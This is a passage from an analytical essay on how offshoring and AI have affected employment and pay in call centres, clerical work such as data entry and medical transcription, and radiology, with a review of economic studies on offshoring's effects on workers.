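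He also points out that unemployment fell between 2021 and July 2026, from 9 to about 5 percent in the Philippines and from around 7 to 6 percent in India. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and outsourcing employs 1.9 million of the around 50 million people in the Philippine labour force. If the industry had cut 5 percent of its workers and none had found other jobs, the unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.2 percentage points.

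Slok calls the effect a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption. A 15 percent rise in productivity would leave total employment unchanged only if the elasticity of demand were about 1.5, according to the formula from the section on programmers and again assuming that labour is 70 percent of costs. That seems high for customer service, since few people would call their bank more often because each call costs the bank less. Philippine employment could grow with a much lower elasticity if companies were moving calls there from richer countries, which would also fit Revelio's figures.

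IBPAP has also lowered its 2022 target of 2.5 million jobs and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. Sellers reports that it now expects 1.85 to 2.14 million jobs and $43.3 to $50.5 billion, and gives AI, changing customer behaviour and foreign competition as reasons. The low end of the jobs range is below the 1.9 million the industry had in 2025, although revenue would still be higher than it was then. The Straits Times notes that the old target required growth of about 9.6 percent a year, so part of the cut corrects an unrealistic plan. Proposals in Washington to discourage foreign call centres could also make American clients delay expansion in the Philippines, regardless of AI.

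Cavell expects the number of agents worldwide to rise to 16.8 million by 2029, 1.9 million fewer than it would expect without automation. If Revelio is right about the last two years, this growth has not started yet.

### Company cases

In September 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said it had cut 4,000 customer service jobs because AI meant that "I need less heads". Sina Finance's *AI重塑全球客服行业* (2026) reports that Microsoft has reduced its customer support staff from 50,000 to 40,000 as it introduces AI. Uber laid off 10 percent of its customer service team in July 2026 (Moon, *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*, 2026). Boero's *L'IA a commencé à dépecer le service client* (2026) reports that such cuts also affect contractors around the world, so some of the losses may eventually show up in the Philippine figures.

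In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced a smaller cut of 45 customer service jobs, which it said a new AI voice system had made unnecessary. The union objected that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer them. In August the bank cancelled the cut and admitted that it had misjudged its need for the staff. But a year later Sina Finance listed the bank among the companies speeding up their use of AI for routine enquiries.

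Layoff figures understate job losses in call centres because companies can also cut staff by not replacing agents who leave. About half of customer service agents leave within a year, according to McKinsey figures in *AI shakes up the call center industry*. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would lose a fifth of its agents in four or five months. In a survey by Gartner (2026), 31 percent of customer service managers had made or planned layoffs because of AI, while 63 percent were reducing staff gradually through attrition.

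Forecasts for the industry have been unreliable in both directions. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2025 that customer support jobs would be "totally, totally gone", and in May 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly AI would displace workers. Forrester, which made the most quoted offshoring forecast, now thinks half of call centre workers could lose their jobs to AI by 2030, according to Lenta.ru's account of a Bloomberg article.

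### Where the workers went

Revelio followed people who left call centres in the middle-income countries it studied. Only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, software, data or "customer success", which means helping business clients use a product. Median pay in those jobs was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These figures include people who left by choice, so workers who lost their jobs to AI may have done worse.

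The US figures show what the likely alternative jobs pay, though they do not follow individual workers. The median representative earned $44,770 in 2025. Receptionists earned 15 percent less and retail sales workers 21 percent less. Computer support specialists earned 40 percent more, but many of those jobs require qualifications that representatives do not need. The lower-paid alternatives are mostly in shops or at front desks, where the worker has to be present.

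## Data entry clerks, bookkeepers and medical transcriptionists

The warnings about offshoring seem most justified for clerical work. Data entry keyers shared the top score on Blinder's index with programmers, and employers now have fewer than half as many keyers as in 2005. Growth in software development more than made up for the lost programming jobs, but most occupations close to data entry have shrunk too.

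Blinder dated his employment figures to 2004, but his number for data entry keyers is identical to the one in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, so the table covers the 20 years from 2005 to 2025. The 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| | Blinder's score | 2005 | 2025 | Total change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 100 | 296,700 | 127,080 | −57% | −4.2% |
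| Medical transcriptionists | 95 | 90,380 | 41,550 | −54% | −3.8% |
| Billing clerks | 90 | 513,020 | 404,060 | −21% | −1.2% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 84 | 1,815,340 | 1,373,680 | −24% | −1.4% |

The yearly rate is the constant annual percentage fall that would produce the total change. For data entry, (127,080 / 296,700)^(1/20) is 0.958, a fall of 4.2 percent a year. At these rates, the number of data entry keyers would halve about every 16 years and the number of bookkeeping clerks about every 50. The four occupations together lost 770,000 jobs while total US employment grew by 19 percent.

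Bookkeeping probably shrank more slowly because the job is more varied and its employers are more scattered. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, no broad industry employs more than 14 percent of these clerks. Some keep all of an organisation's accounts and also handle payroll, purchasing and bank deposits. A building firm with one such clerk would have to write instructions and supervise a foreign supplier to save part of one salary.

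### Routine work and remote work

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning tasks that follow explicit rules. A programmer can write the rules for adding up a column of invoices but not for calming an angry customer. They expected computers to help people with problem-solving and complex communication instead of replacing them.

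Blinder agreed that routine tasks are easier to move abroad, other things equal, and that the two criteria "overlap quite a bit". But he thought the need for personal contact was a better guide to offshoring. A scientist at a drug company does work that nobody could reduce to rules, yet the laboratory could be in another country. Ron Hira, in the Population Reference Bureau article, reported that most studies of offshoring used both criteria, asking whether workers could do a job remotely and whether it could be written down as a set of rules.

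| | Mostly follows rules | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Location matters little** | Data entry, billing | Editing manuscripts, drug research |
| **Worker must be on the spot** | Sorting mail, filing paper records | Surgery, child care |

Offshoring threatens the jobs in the top row, and conventional software threatens those in the left-hand column. Clerks such as data entry keyers face both threats. Comparing them with clerks whose work was also routine but harder to move abroad gives a rough idea of how much offshoring added to their job losses.

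| | Blinder's score | 2005 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard operators | 50 | 194,980 | 34,280 | −82% |
| Word processors and typists | 94 | 153,580 | 35,010 | −77% |
| File clerks | 50 | 229,830 | 73,440 | −68% |
| Data entry keyers | 100 | 296,700 | 127,080 | −57% |
| Postal mail sorters | 25 | 208,600 | 105,200 | −50% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 93 | 239,120 | 214,260 | −10% |

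Blinder's scores do not predict which of these occupations shrank most. Mail sorters have to work where the mail is, yet employers cut half of them. American companies were sending insurance claims work to India by 2003, yet the number of insurance claims clerks barely fell. Data entry would therefore probably have shrunk a great deal even without offshoring.

Six occupations are too few for a statistical test, and the comparison has flaws. Mail sorters lost work partly because people sent fewer letters. File clerks may have lost some jobs to offshoring, since someone abroad can manage a company's paper files once they have been scanned. Blinder himself doubted that file clerks were safe from offshoring.

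### Medical transcription

Medical transcriptionists turn doctors' dictation into written reports. In 2001 they usually listened to a recording through a headset, paused it with a foot pedal and typed the text into a word processor (Shniper, 2001, *Medical transcriptionists*). In 2005 the official job definition still mentioned the headset and pedal, and employers had 90,380 transcriptionists on their payrolls.

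Medical transcription was easy to offshore but hard to automate. A hospital could send a recording to a typist in India as easily as to one across town, but nobody could write explicit rules for understanding unclear dictation. Blinder noted in 2007 that companies had already moved some transcription abroad, though no official count shows how much.

Offshoring had not emptied the occupation of medical transcription by 2010, when such an effect should have been visible. An older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists* guide put the number of jobs that year at 95,100, including the self-employed, and forecast 5,600 more by 2020. Instead, the bureau counted only 49,530 transcriptionists in May 2020, not including the self-employed. The self-employed are unlikely to account for much of the difference, because in 2025 the count that included them was only about 1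 percent higher than the count of employees.

Speech recognition fits the timing of this collapse better than offshoring does. The software writes a first draft of the report, and the transcriptionist listens to the recording and corrects the errors. It learns from many examples of speech, so it does not need the explicit rules that Autor, Levy and Murnane thought computers required. According to the current edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*, updated in August 2026, transcriptionists most commonly correct such drafts and less often type from a recording. Offshoring may still have contributed after 2010, since foreign transcription companies could use the same software.

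AI scribes listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note from it, so the doctor has nothing to dictate. The bureau expects fewer transcriptionists partly because doctors can increasingly document visits in real time. Employers had 48,680 transcriptionists in May 2022 and 41,550 in May 2025, a fall of 15 percent.

The remaining jobs also pay less. Median pay rose from $15.82 an hour in 2010 to $19.43 in 2025, but fell about 17 percent after inflation. In programming, median pay rose after inflation, as the better-paid design work stayed in the United States. In transcription, software took over the typing, and people were left to check the text. Transcriptionists earn the least, about $33,000 a year, in the industry that includes transcription companies and temporary help firms. Hospitals pay about $47,000. The largest share of transcriptionists, 39 percent,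 now work in doctors' offices, where some also answer the telephone and greet patients. Those duties may have kept some of the jobs there.

### Why the losses cannot be divided between the two causes

Even perfect records would not settle how many clerical jobs were lost to offshoring and how many to software. Suppose a group of hospitals employs 100 typists and sends 30 percent of the typing to India, leaving 70. Ten years later it buys speech recognition software that halves the labour needed for each report, leaving 35.

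The hospitals have cut 65 American jobs. Offshoring alone would have eliminated 30 and software alone 50, with 15 jobs counted in both figures. Offshoring accounts for 30 of the losses if one counts the jobs it eliminated at the time, but for only 15 if one counts how many more typists the hospitals would have today without it, because the software would have eliminated the other 15 later.

The software also eliminates 15 typing jobs in India, which American statistics do not count. Those statistics can therefore understate how much automation affected an occupation that companies offshored early.

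Michael Handel faced a similar problem in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which he compared growth before and after 2008 in occupations that writers on automation had named as threatened by robots and AI. To isolate the effect of AI, he would have had to remove the effects of older changes such as office software, online self-service and offshoring, some of which were still under way. He found that this was not always possible in practice.

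In its current guides, the bureau attributes the expected decline in bookkeeping clerks to software that automates their tasks, and the expected decline in transcriptionists to speech recognition and related tools. Neither guide mentions offshoring, but these explanations concern the next ten years and do not rule out a larger role for offshoring in the 2000s.

### How the workers left

Employment totals do not show whether clerks retired or were laid off. But so many clerks leave every year that employers could have made most of these cuts without layoffs. The bureau expects about 144,100 openings a year for bookkeeping clerks until 2035, all of them to replace people who change occupation or stop working. From 2005 to 2025 the occupation shrank by an average of 22,000 jobs a year. If people left at a similar rate in those years, employers could have shrunk the occupation that much by leaving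 about one vacancy in seven or eight unfilled.

Transcriptionists leave even faster than bookkeeping clerks. The bureau expects 6,200 openings a year in an occupation of 42,000, and the recent decline has been about 2,400 jobs a year. Departures could absorb job losses less easily in data entry, where employment has fallen by about 9 percent a year since 2023, close to the rate at which bookkeeping clerks are expected to leave. If data entry keyers leave at the same rate, employers could avoid layoffs only by hiring almost nobody.

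A company that uses temps can also cut jobs without announcing a layoff, by letting their assignments end. In May 2023 about 12 percent of data entry keyers worked in employment services, the industry that includes temp agencies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

These figures show that employers could cut jobs gradually, but not that they always did. Departures do not always happen in the offices where an employer wants to cut jobs, and a company that moves a whole department abroad usually has to lay off the department's staff.

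### Whether the decline has sped up

Writing a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Handel found little sign that job losses had accelerated in the occupations he studied. Since then, the employer survey has recorded faster declines in all four clerical occupations.

| | Earlier change per year | Recent change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | −3.6% (2005–23) | −9.2% (2023–25) |
| Medical transcriptionists | −3.6% (2005–22) | −5.1% (2022–25) |
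| Billing clerks | −1.1% (2005–24) | −3.2% (2024–25) |
| Bookkeeping clerks | −1.0% (2005–23) | −4.4% (2023–25) |
| Full-time data entry keyers (household survey) | −4.2% (2005–23) | −1.4% (2023–25) |

The evidence is strongest for bookkeeping. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 1,501,910 bookkeeping clerks in 2023. The standard error was 0.4 percent, so sampling error cannot explain a fall of almost 9 percent in two years, most of which came in the second year.

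The evidence on data entry is less clear. In the household survey, the number of full-time data entry keyers hardly changed, from 185,000 in 2023 to 180,000 in 2025, according to FRED. Employers may have cut mainly part-time workers, whom that series excludes, or the household sample may be too small to show the change. The recent fall of 18 percent in two years also has a precedent, since the number of data entry keyers fell by about the same percentage between 2002 and late 2004, from 376,970 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*) to 307,400 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2004*). For transcriptionists, the recent decline is probably slower than the one in the 2010s.

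AI is a plausible reason for the faster losses, since it can read invoices and forms whose layout varies too much for older software. But companies that learned to manage remote bookkeepers during the pandemic may also have hired more of them abroad. Some jobs may have been retitled rather than lost. Employers reported 131,000 more medical secretaries in May 2025 than a year earlier, and some of them may do work that billing clerks used to do.

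The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the declines to slow again. In its *Fastest declining occupations*, data entry keyers rank fourth, with a forecast fall of 25.5 percent between 2025 and 2035, or about 2.9 percent a year. The bureau forecasts a loss of 85,600 bookkeeping clerk jobs over the same ten years. Employers cut almost that many, 82,000, between May 2024 and May 2025, from a total of 1,455,770. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau warns that its method, which assumes technology will progress at its historical pace, is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

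## Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose illness from X-rays, CT and MRI scans and other medical images. They train for many years and earn far more than clerks, but they too do much of their work at a screen. Commentators have twice cited them as skilled workers about to lose their jobs, first to doctors in India and then to AI, but both times the jobs stayed in American hospitals.

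### Why scans looked easy to send abroad

By 2003 an American hospital could send a CT scan to Bangalore almost as easily as to another room in the building. Brice (2003) reported in *Globalization comes to radiology* that employers offered American radiologists an average of $317,000 a year, while an Indian radiologist able to read CT, MRI and ultrasound typically earned about $26,000. Radiologists in India could also read scans taken during the American night in their normal working day. American radiologists were scarce, too. An economist at the American College of Radiology, a professional association, estimated that the country had enough scans in 2001 to employ 7,000 more.

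Distance did not seem to reduce accuracy. Arjun Kalyanpur, a radiologist at Yale-New Haven Hospital, moved home to India for family reasons and went on reading Yale's scans. "I was taking my own job with me," Kalyanpur said. After a trial, Kalyanpur and some Yale colleagues published a paper showing that the readings from India were as accurate as those done in New Haven, according to The New York Times' *Who's Reading Your X-Ray?* (2003). But Kalyanpur had trained at Yale and Cornell, so the trial did not measure how well radiologists trained in India would do.

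Wipro, a large Indian outsourcing company, employed 12 such radiologists in 2003 and planned to have at least 500 by the end of 2005. Mankiw and Swagel recall that in January 2004 Senator Charles Schumer and a former Treasury official cited radiologists and software engineers in arguing that the case for free trade no longer held.

### What Levy and Yu found

*Offshoring Radiology Services to India* (Levy and Yu, 2006) concluded that about 15 Indian radiologists were reading American scans, or one for every 1,800 radiologists in the United States. Yu spent three weeks in India in 2005 studying two firms, and the pair interviewed radiologists in the client countries. An earlier search by Levy and two colleagues had found only one Indian group, with three radiologists, and Levy guessed that the country might have about 20, according to Health Imaging's *Researchers*.

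Levy and Yu explain the small number partly by the nature of the work. Companies mostly offshored work that they could write down as rules, but radiologists cannot fully explain how they recognise a tumour. They compare each scan with the many they have seen before, and they gain that experience during a four-year supervised hospital residency. A client also cannot judge a new radiologist from a few samples, because every case is different.

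Few Indian doctors had the necessary experience. India had about 5,500 radiologists for 1.08 billion people, and at least a third of them held a lower qualification that did not require a residency. That left at most 3,700 with the higher qualification, or 14 percent of the American number. Indian hospitals were already short of radiologists, and accredited programmes trained only 256 more a year. India could not have replaced America's radiologists within a decade even if American law had allowed it.

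Britain and Singapore were more open to foreign doctors, but their radiologists did not lose jobs either. In 2004 Britain's National Health Service hired a private company, Alliance Medical, to take and read MRI scans. Alliance first used many Belgian radiologists, whose terminology differed enough from British usage to cause misunderstandings. An Indian firm later won some of the work but began by employing British-registered radiologists in Britain. Singapore sent X-rays from two public clinics to India, which cut the wait for results from two weeks to less than a day. Both countries were short of radiologists, and their governments wanted to clear a backlog.

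### Overnight reading

American hospitals sent large numbers of scans abroad, but mostly to American doctors. A small hospital's emergency room might order half a dozen urgent scans a night, too few to justify a night-shift radiologist but enough to keep waking the one on call. Companies known as nighthawks pooled scans from many hospitals and sent them to radiologists in places where it was daytime, who sent back a preliminary reading to guide immediate treatment. A local radiologist read each scan again the next morning and signed the report.

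The 2005 annual report (*Form 10-K*) of NightHawk Radiology, the market leader, lists 47 radiologists, typically US citizens, who worked mainly from Sydney and Zurich. They served 860 hospitals, about 15 percent of the US total. The company's revenue grew from $4.7 million in 2002 to $64.1 million in 2005. At the $50 to $80 a reading that Brice reported, that would be about a million readings a year. Americans had some 420 million imaging procedures in 2003, so NightHawk read perhaps only one scan in 400.

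These companies made money by keeping each radiologist busy for a whole shift, which a small hospital could not do at night. They did not depend on cheap labour. Levy and Yu estimate that a fifth of American hospitals were buying such services by 2005. Some observers assumed that low-paid foreigners were reading the scans, and took that figure as a sign that American radiologists were under heavy pressure from foreign competitors.

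### What kept Indian doctors out

To read American scans, a radiologist had to complete a residency in the United States, pass the American board examinations and hold a licence in the state where the hospital took the scan. The hospital also had to grant the radiologist privileges, or permission to practise there. On average, each of NightHawk's radiologists had licences in 34 states and privileges at 415 hospitals. The company employed more than 40 people full-time to obtain and renew these licences and privileges, almost one for each radiologist.

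Liability was the next obstacle. Levy and Yu studied an unnamed firm, closely resembling Wipro, that tried to use Indian radiologists as "virtual residents". American hospitals already let trainees read scans under supervision, and an American radiologist would check the Indian readings the next morning. But the firm could not get malpractice insurance unless a board-certified radiologist reviewed each report before it left India. Without insurance it could not attract customers, and it gave up after several months.

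Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, does not pay for most services performed abroad. Levy and Yu write that the government adopted this restriction to guard against patients going to Mexico or Canada for treatment. *Services Not Provided Within United States* (2007), an instruction from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explicitly applied the restriction to a radiologist in India reading an American scan. Foreign radiologists therefore mostly did preliminary readings, and an American radiologist still had to do the final one. The possible saving was limited anyway, because the radiologist received only 15 to 20 percent of Medicare's payment for a CT or MRI scan, and the scanner's owner received the rest.

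Doctors also had unusual power over who could compete with them. The New York Times reported that Yale ended Kalyanpur's programme, apparently because of internal complaints. The hospital said that communications cost too much and that it did not need the service. Massachusetts General Hospital considered an overnight reading room in Bangalore staffed by its own radiologists. Its head of radiology told Brice that none of them would move there, even on their American salaries. Levy and Yu, apparently describing the same plan, write that the hospital dropped it after an outcry from American radiologists, who had read that it would use uncertified Indian doctors. Yet radiologists willingly bought overnight help for themselves. About 372 of NightHawk's 463 customers were radiology practices.

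A related service that requires no medical licence gives some idea of how much the licensing rules mattered. In this service, technologists combine the flat images from a scan into a three-dimensional model. The firm that had failed with virtual residents won some of this work from a large American teaching hospital after seven months of unpaid trials. The hospital sent it only night and weekend cases, and paid more for them than for weekday work at home. It kept most of the work at home because it wanted its technologists close to its doctors and researchers.

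### Hinton's prediction

Levy and Yu warned that computers would eventually affect radiologists more than "anything from Bangalore". This was still a distant prospect in 2006. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had approved image-reading software only for finding possible signs of cancer in mammograms and lung images. In both cases the software provided only a second opinion.

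Deep learning, which trains neural networks on many examples, let software recognise patterns that radiologists struggle to describe. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on such networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* reports that Hinton added, "We've got plenty of radiologists already."

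Others found this plausible. Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton, did not object. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel reports that writers on automation thought machines might soon replace people in reading various things, including radiological images.

Hinton's technical forecast was broadly right, though it took longer to come true than he predicted. AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, Knowable Magazine reports. *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, published by The Decoder, reports that in 2025 Hinton admitted he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and said AI was making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them. His career advice was much worse than his technical forecast. An American radiologist needs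 about nine years of medical school and hospital training, so a student who started in 2016 would have finished around 2025, during a shortage.

### Radiologists in 2025 and 2026

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic, which develops its own AI tools, has increased its staff of radiologists by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business). In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

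Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, but after inflation that is only about as much as the $317,000 employers offered in 2002–03. The two figures come from different surveys, but they suggest that radiologists have kept their high incomes, not that AI has made them richer. Their caseloads also rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools have made scans quicker and cheaper to produce.

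By December 2025 the FDA's list of authorised AI devices included 1,039 for radiology, nearly 80 percent of the total, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). The FDA authorises each device for a stated use, so the large number does not mean that AI can read any scan. Still, one tool used at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

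Companies have tested few of these tools on patients before selling them. Of the 1,430 AI devices of all kinds on the FDA's list at the end of 2025, 1,376 took a streamlined route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. That route generally requires the maker to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. MIT researchers found registered forward-looking trials for just 0.3 percent of the radiology tools, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Hospitals therefore have a medical reason for caution as well as a legal one.

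### Which barriers also slow AI

| Barrier | Radiologist in India | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Years of residency, with few places | Companies can copy a trained system at little cost |
| Permission to practise | A licence in each state and privileges at each hospital | One FDA authorisation covers the country, but AI cannot sign the report |
| Liability | No malpractice insurance without US certification | The radiologist who signs is responsible; unsettled if AI works alone |
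| Medicare | No payment for readings done abroad | Payment if a licensed doctor does the final reading |
| The profession | Opposed uncertified competitors | Buys AI as a tool |

Radiologists now use AI in much the way Wipro hoped they would use its Indian doctors. In 2003 Wipro offered a service in which Indian radiologists drafted reports for American radiologists to check, edit and sign. The company said this made the Americans 30 to 40 percent more productive, and one of its managers called it "like manual computer-aided diagnosis". The plan for 500 radiologists failed, but AI companies now sell a similar service. Rad AI's software, for example, drafts the conclusions of a report and saves a radiologist nearly an hour a shift.

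The rules on payment and liability make it hard for a hospital to do without radiologists, but they do not determine how many it needs. With 25 percent more scans than in 2018, AI would have to cut the reading time per scan by 20 percent to return total reading time to its 2018 level (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). If AI cut the time per scan by half, reading would take 37.5 percent fewer hours than in 2018, even with a doctor still signing every report. Radiologists could spend some of the hours saved advising other doctors or performing procedures, but hospitals might also hire fewer radiologists.

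The American College of Radiology disputes that AI has saved work so far. It argues that AI and sharper scans produce more images to examine, and it opposed a 2.5 percent "efficiency" cut in Medicare's fees for 2026 for that reason. The College has an interest in making this argument because radiologists would lose income from the cut, but the rising caseload is consistent with its claim.

The remaining barriers could also fall faster for AI than they could have for foreign doctors. Even if Congress had let Medicare pay for readings from India in 2006, the shortage of Indian radiologists would have limited how much work moved. Hospitals across the country could adopt AI within a few years if Medicare began paying for scans that AI read alone, and courts or insurers settled who was liable for mistakes.

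### One protected profession

Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiology shows most jobs are probably "reasonably safe" in the medium run, unless AI becomes able to do entire jobs. Radiologists alone are weak evidence for a claim about most jobs. Their patients were ageing and needed more scans, training places limited their numbers, and Medicare would not pay for a scan unless a doctor read it, a protection that programmers and bookkeepers lack. Any of these could explain why radiologists kept their jobs, and one occupation is not enough to show which mattered.

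Unlike radiologists, medical transcriptionists needed no licence, and no law required hospitals to employ them. In 2003 Children's Hospital of Wisconsin was already sending some of its doctors' dictation to India. The number of transcriptionists has fallen by more than half since 2005. Licensing is not the only difference between the two jobs, since typing a diagnosis is also much easier than making one.

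## What offshoring did to jobs and pay overall

Economists have tried to estimate the effects of offshoring by comparing industries, occupations or workers with more and less exposure to foreign competition, because the history of a single occupation doesn't show how many jobs it would have had without offshoring. They mostly find small effects on total employment and average pay, but large losses for some workers who had to change occupation.

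### Employment by industry

In *Does Service Offshoring Lead to Job Losses?*, Amiti and Wei (2009) examined American manufacturing between 1992 and 2000. Manufacturers buy some services, such as software, insurance and bookkeeping, from abroad. Nobody records these imports by industry, so Amiti and Wei estimated them. In 2000, for example, business services made up 12 percent of the average industry's non-energy purchases, and the country imported 2.2 percent of its business services, so imported business services were about 0.3 percent of purchases. Imports of all five kinds of service they included rose from an average of 0.18 percent of purchases in 1992 to 0.29 percent in 2000.

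Amiti and Wei then tested whether employment grew more slowly in industries where this share rose faster, after allowing for wages, technology and imported materials. They found no significant effect across 96 broad industries. Across 450 narrower ones, they found that service offshoring had reduced manufacturing employment by 0.4 percent over eight years, or about 70,000 of 17 million jobs. They concluded that within each broad group, job gains in growing industries had offset the losses in shrinking ones.

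That may be right, but the estimates are imprecise. In three of the five versions of the 450-industry test, the combined effect of offshoring in the current and previous year is not significant at the 5 percent level. The method also applies the same national import share to every industry, so it would miss an industry that imported an unusually large share of its software. The data leave out banks, insurers and call centres, and they end in 2000, just as American companies began offshoring office work in earnest.

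### White-collar jobs by skill

Total employment does not change when a company hires a lawyer and cuts a bookkeeper, so *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment* (Crinò, 2007) looked at 58 white-collar occupations within 144 industries from 1997 to 2002. It estimated how employers' demand for each occupation responded to service imports, then calculated how many people would have worked in each occupation in 2002 if those imports had stayed at their 1997 level.

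Offshoring raised employment by 2 percent in occupations whose average worker had at least a bachelor's degree. Lawyers, management analysts and civil engineers were among those who gained jobs. Offshoring lowered employment by 0.1 percent in occupations that typically required an associate degree, and by 0.4 percent in those that required less education. But at every skill level, occupations tended to lose jobs if their work was routine, impersonal and easy to send over a data line.

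These effects are tiny compared with the almost 1.5 million white-collar jobs that were lost over the same five years. The published version of the study, Crino (2010), extends the data to 2006 and reports the same pattern by skill and tradability.

Crinò also had to estimate service imports, by assuming that each industry's share of the national total stayed at its 1997 level. The resulting measure averages 2.5 percent of purchases in 1997, about ten times Amiti and Wei's figure for that year. Crinò counted more kinds of services and included what companies bought from their own foreign offices, which probably explains much of the gap. Because the two measures differ so much, the exact size of the effects in either study deserves little weight.

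The Bureau of Labor Statistics identified 160 service occupations that companies might be able to offshore. The Congressional Research Service reports that employment and wages in these occupations grew slightly faster than in service occupations overall between 2001 and 2007. This does not contradict Crinò, because these growth figures, like those in Ozimek's test, don't show what would have happened without offshoring.

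### Workers who changed occupation

Liu and Trefler (2019), in *A sorted tale of globalization*, followed individual workers using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, which interviews many of the same people in March of two successive years. They used these pairs of interviews from 1996 to 2007 to see who had changed occupation, lost work or taken a pay cut. They then compared the results with the growth in American purchases of services from unrelated companies in China and India, matching each type of service to the occupations that performed it.

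By one estimate, rising imports over ten years increased the share of white-collar workers who switched to a lower-paying occupation from 21 to 28 percent, and the share who switched to a higher-paying one from 17 to 23 percent. Average white-collar earnings fell by only 1 percent, but workers who switched to a lower-paying occupation lost 15 percent and those who became unemployed lost 47 percent.

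Some of these estimates changed a great deal between versions of the paper, from Liu and Trefler (2011) to Liu and Trefler (2017) to the final version.

| Effect of service imports over ten years | 2011 draft | 2017 draft | 2019 final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to lower-paying occupations | +17% | +16% | +33% |
| Switching to higher-paying occupations | +4% | – | +35% |
| White-collar unemployment rate | +0.9 points | +0.9 points | +0.5 points, imprecise |
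| Average earnings | −2.3%, only for people who kept their occupation | −2.3% | −1% |
| Earnings of people who switched down | −13.9%, or no clear effect | −15% | −15% |

The 2011 draft's two results for people who moved to lower-paying occupations depend on an assumption about who switches. If less able workers are more likely to make such moves, some of their pay loss reflects their ability rather than the move. The later versions found a loss of about 15 percent even after allowing for this.

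Liu and Trefler's data leave out services that American companies bought from their own offices in India, which were the largest part of the Indian industry in 2003. The data also cover each worker for only two successive years, so the study cannot show how many of the people who lost income later recovered it.

### Why results by industry and by occupation differ

Suppose imports close some factories, and the factories' accountants look for work in hospitals. The extra competition lowers accountants' pay from $60,000 to $57,000 in both factories and hospitals. A researcher who compares the two groups of accountants will find no effect, but comparing accountants with nurses would reveal the 5 percent fall.

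Ebenstein, Harrison and colleagues (2014) used survey data for 1984 to 2002 in *Estimating the Impact of Trade and Offshoring on American Workers*. They found that manufacturing workers in industries with more imports or more jobs abroad did not earn significantly less as a result. But when they compared occupations, using data on more than 3 million workers from across the economy, greater exposure to imports or offshoring was associated with lower pay. Their explanation is that workers can change industries fairly easily, but changing occupations can make years of experience worthless.

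To calculate an occupation's exposure to imports, they averaged import penetration, roughly the imported share of the goods sold, over the industries where its members worked in 1983:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of the occupation's workers in the industry × import penetration in the industry)

An occupation's exposure to imports is the average import penetration of the industries its workers are in, weighted by the share of workers in each. If 60 percent worked in an industry with import penetration of 20 percent and the rest worked in industries with no imports, the occupation's exposure would be 12 percent. A rise of ten percentage points in exposure was associated with about 3 percent lower pay.

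The study measured offshoring by the number of people American multinationals employed abroad. A 10 percent increase in an occupation's exposure to offshoring to low-wage countries was associated with 0.4 percent lower pay, or 0.7 percent lower in the most routine occupations. Greater exposure to offshoring to rich countries was associated with slightly higher pay. The effects were small until the mid-1990s and grew afterwards.

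Ebenstein and colleagues also estimate that workers who changed occupation because of trade lost 12 to 17 percent of their real wages. This is close to the loss Liu and Trefler found for people who switched down, but the estimate is less certain. Liu and Trefler point out that the loss appears only when Ebenstein and colleagues use a statistical technique to isolate the switches that trade caused. A simple comparison of people who switched with people who stayed shows no loss.

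The bigger limitation for office work is that the study covers goods imports and jobs at foreign subsidiaries, not service imports. By its own account, it also cannot fully separate the effects of trade from those of automation, since both affect routine work. Püschel (2023) is more relevant because it uses data on service offshoring and individual wages from 2006 to 2009. Among medium- and high-skilled workers, service offshoring lowered pay in the most tradable occupations and raised it in the least tradable ones. Those years include the financial crisis, so they may not be typical.

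### Why offshoring need not cut jobs or pay

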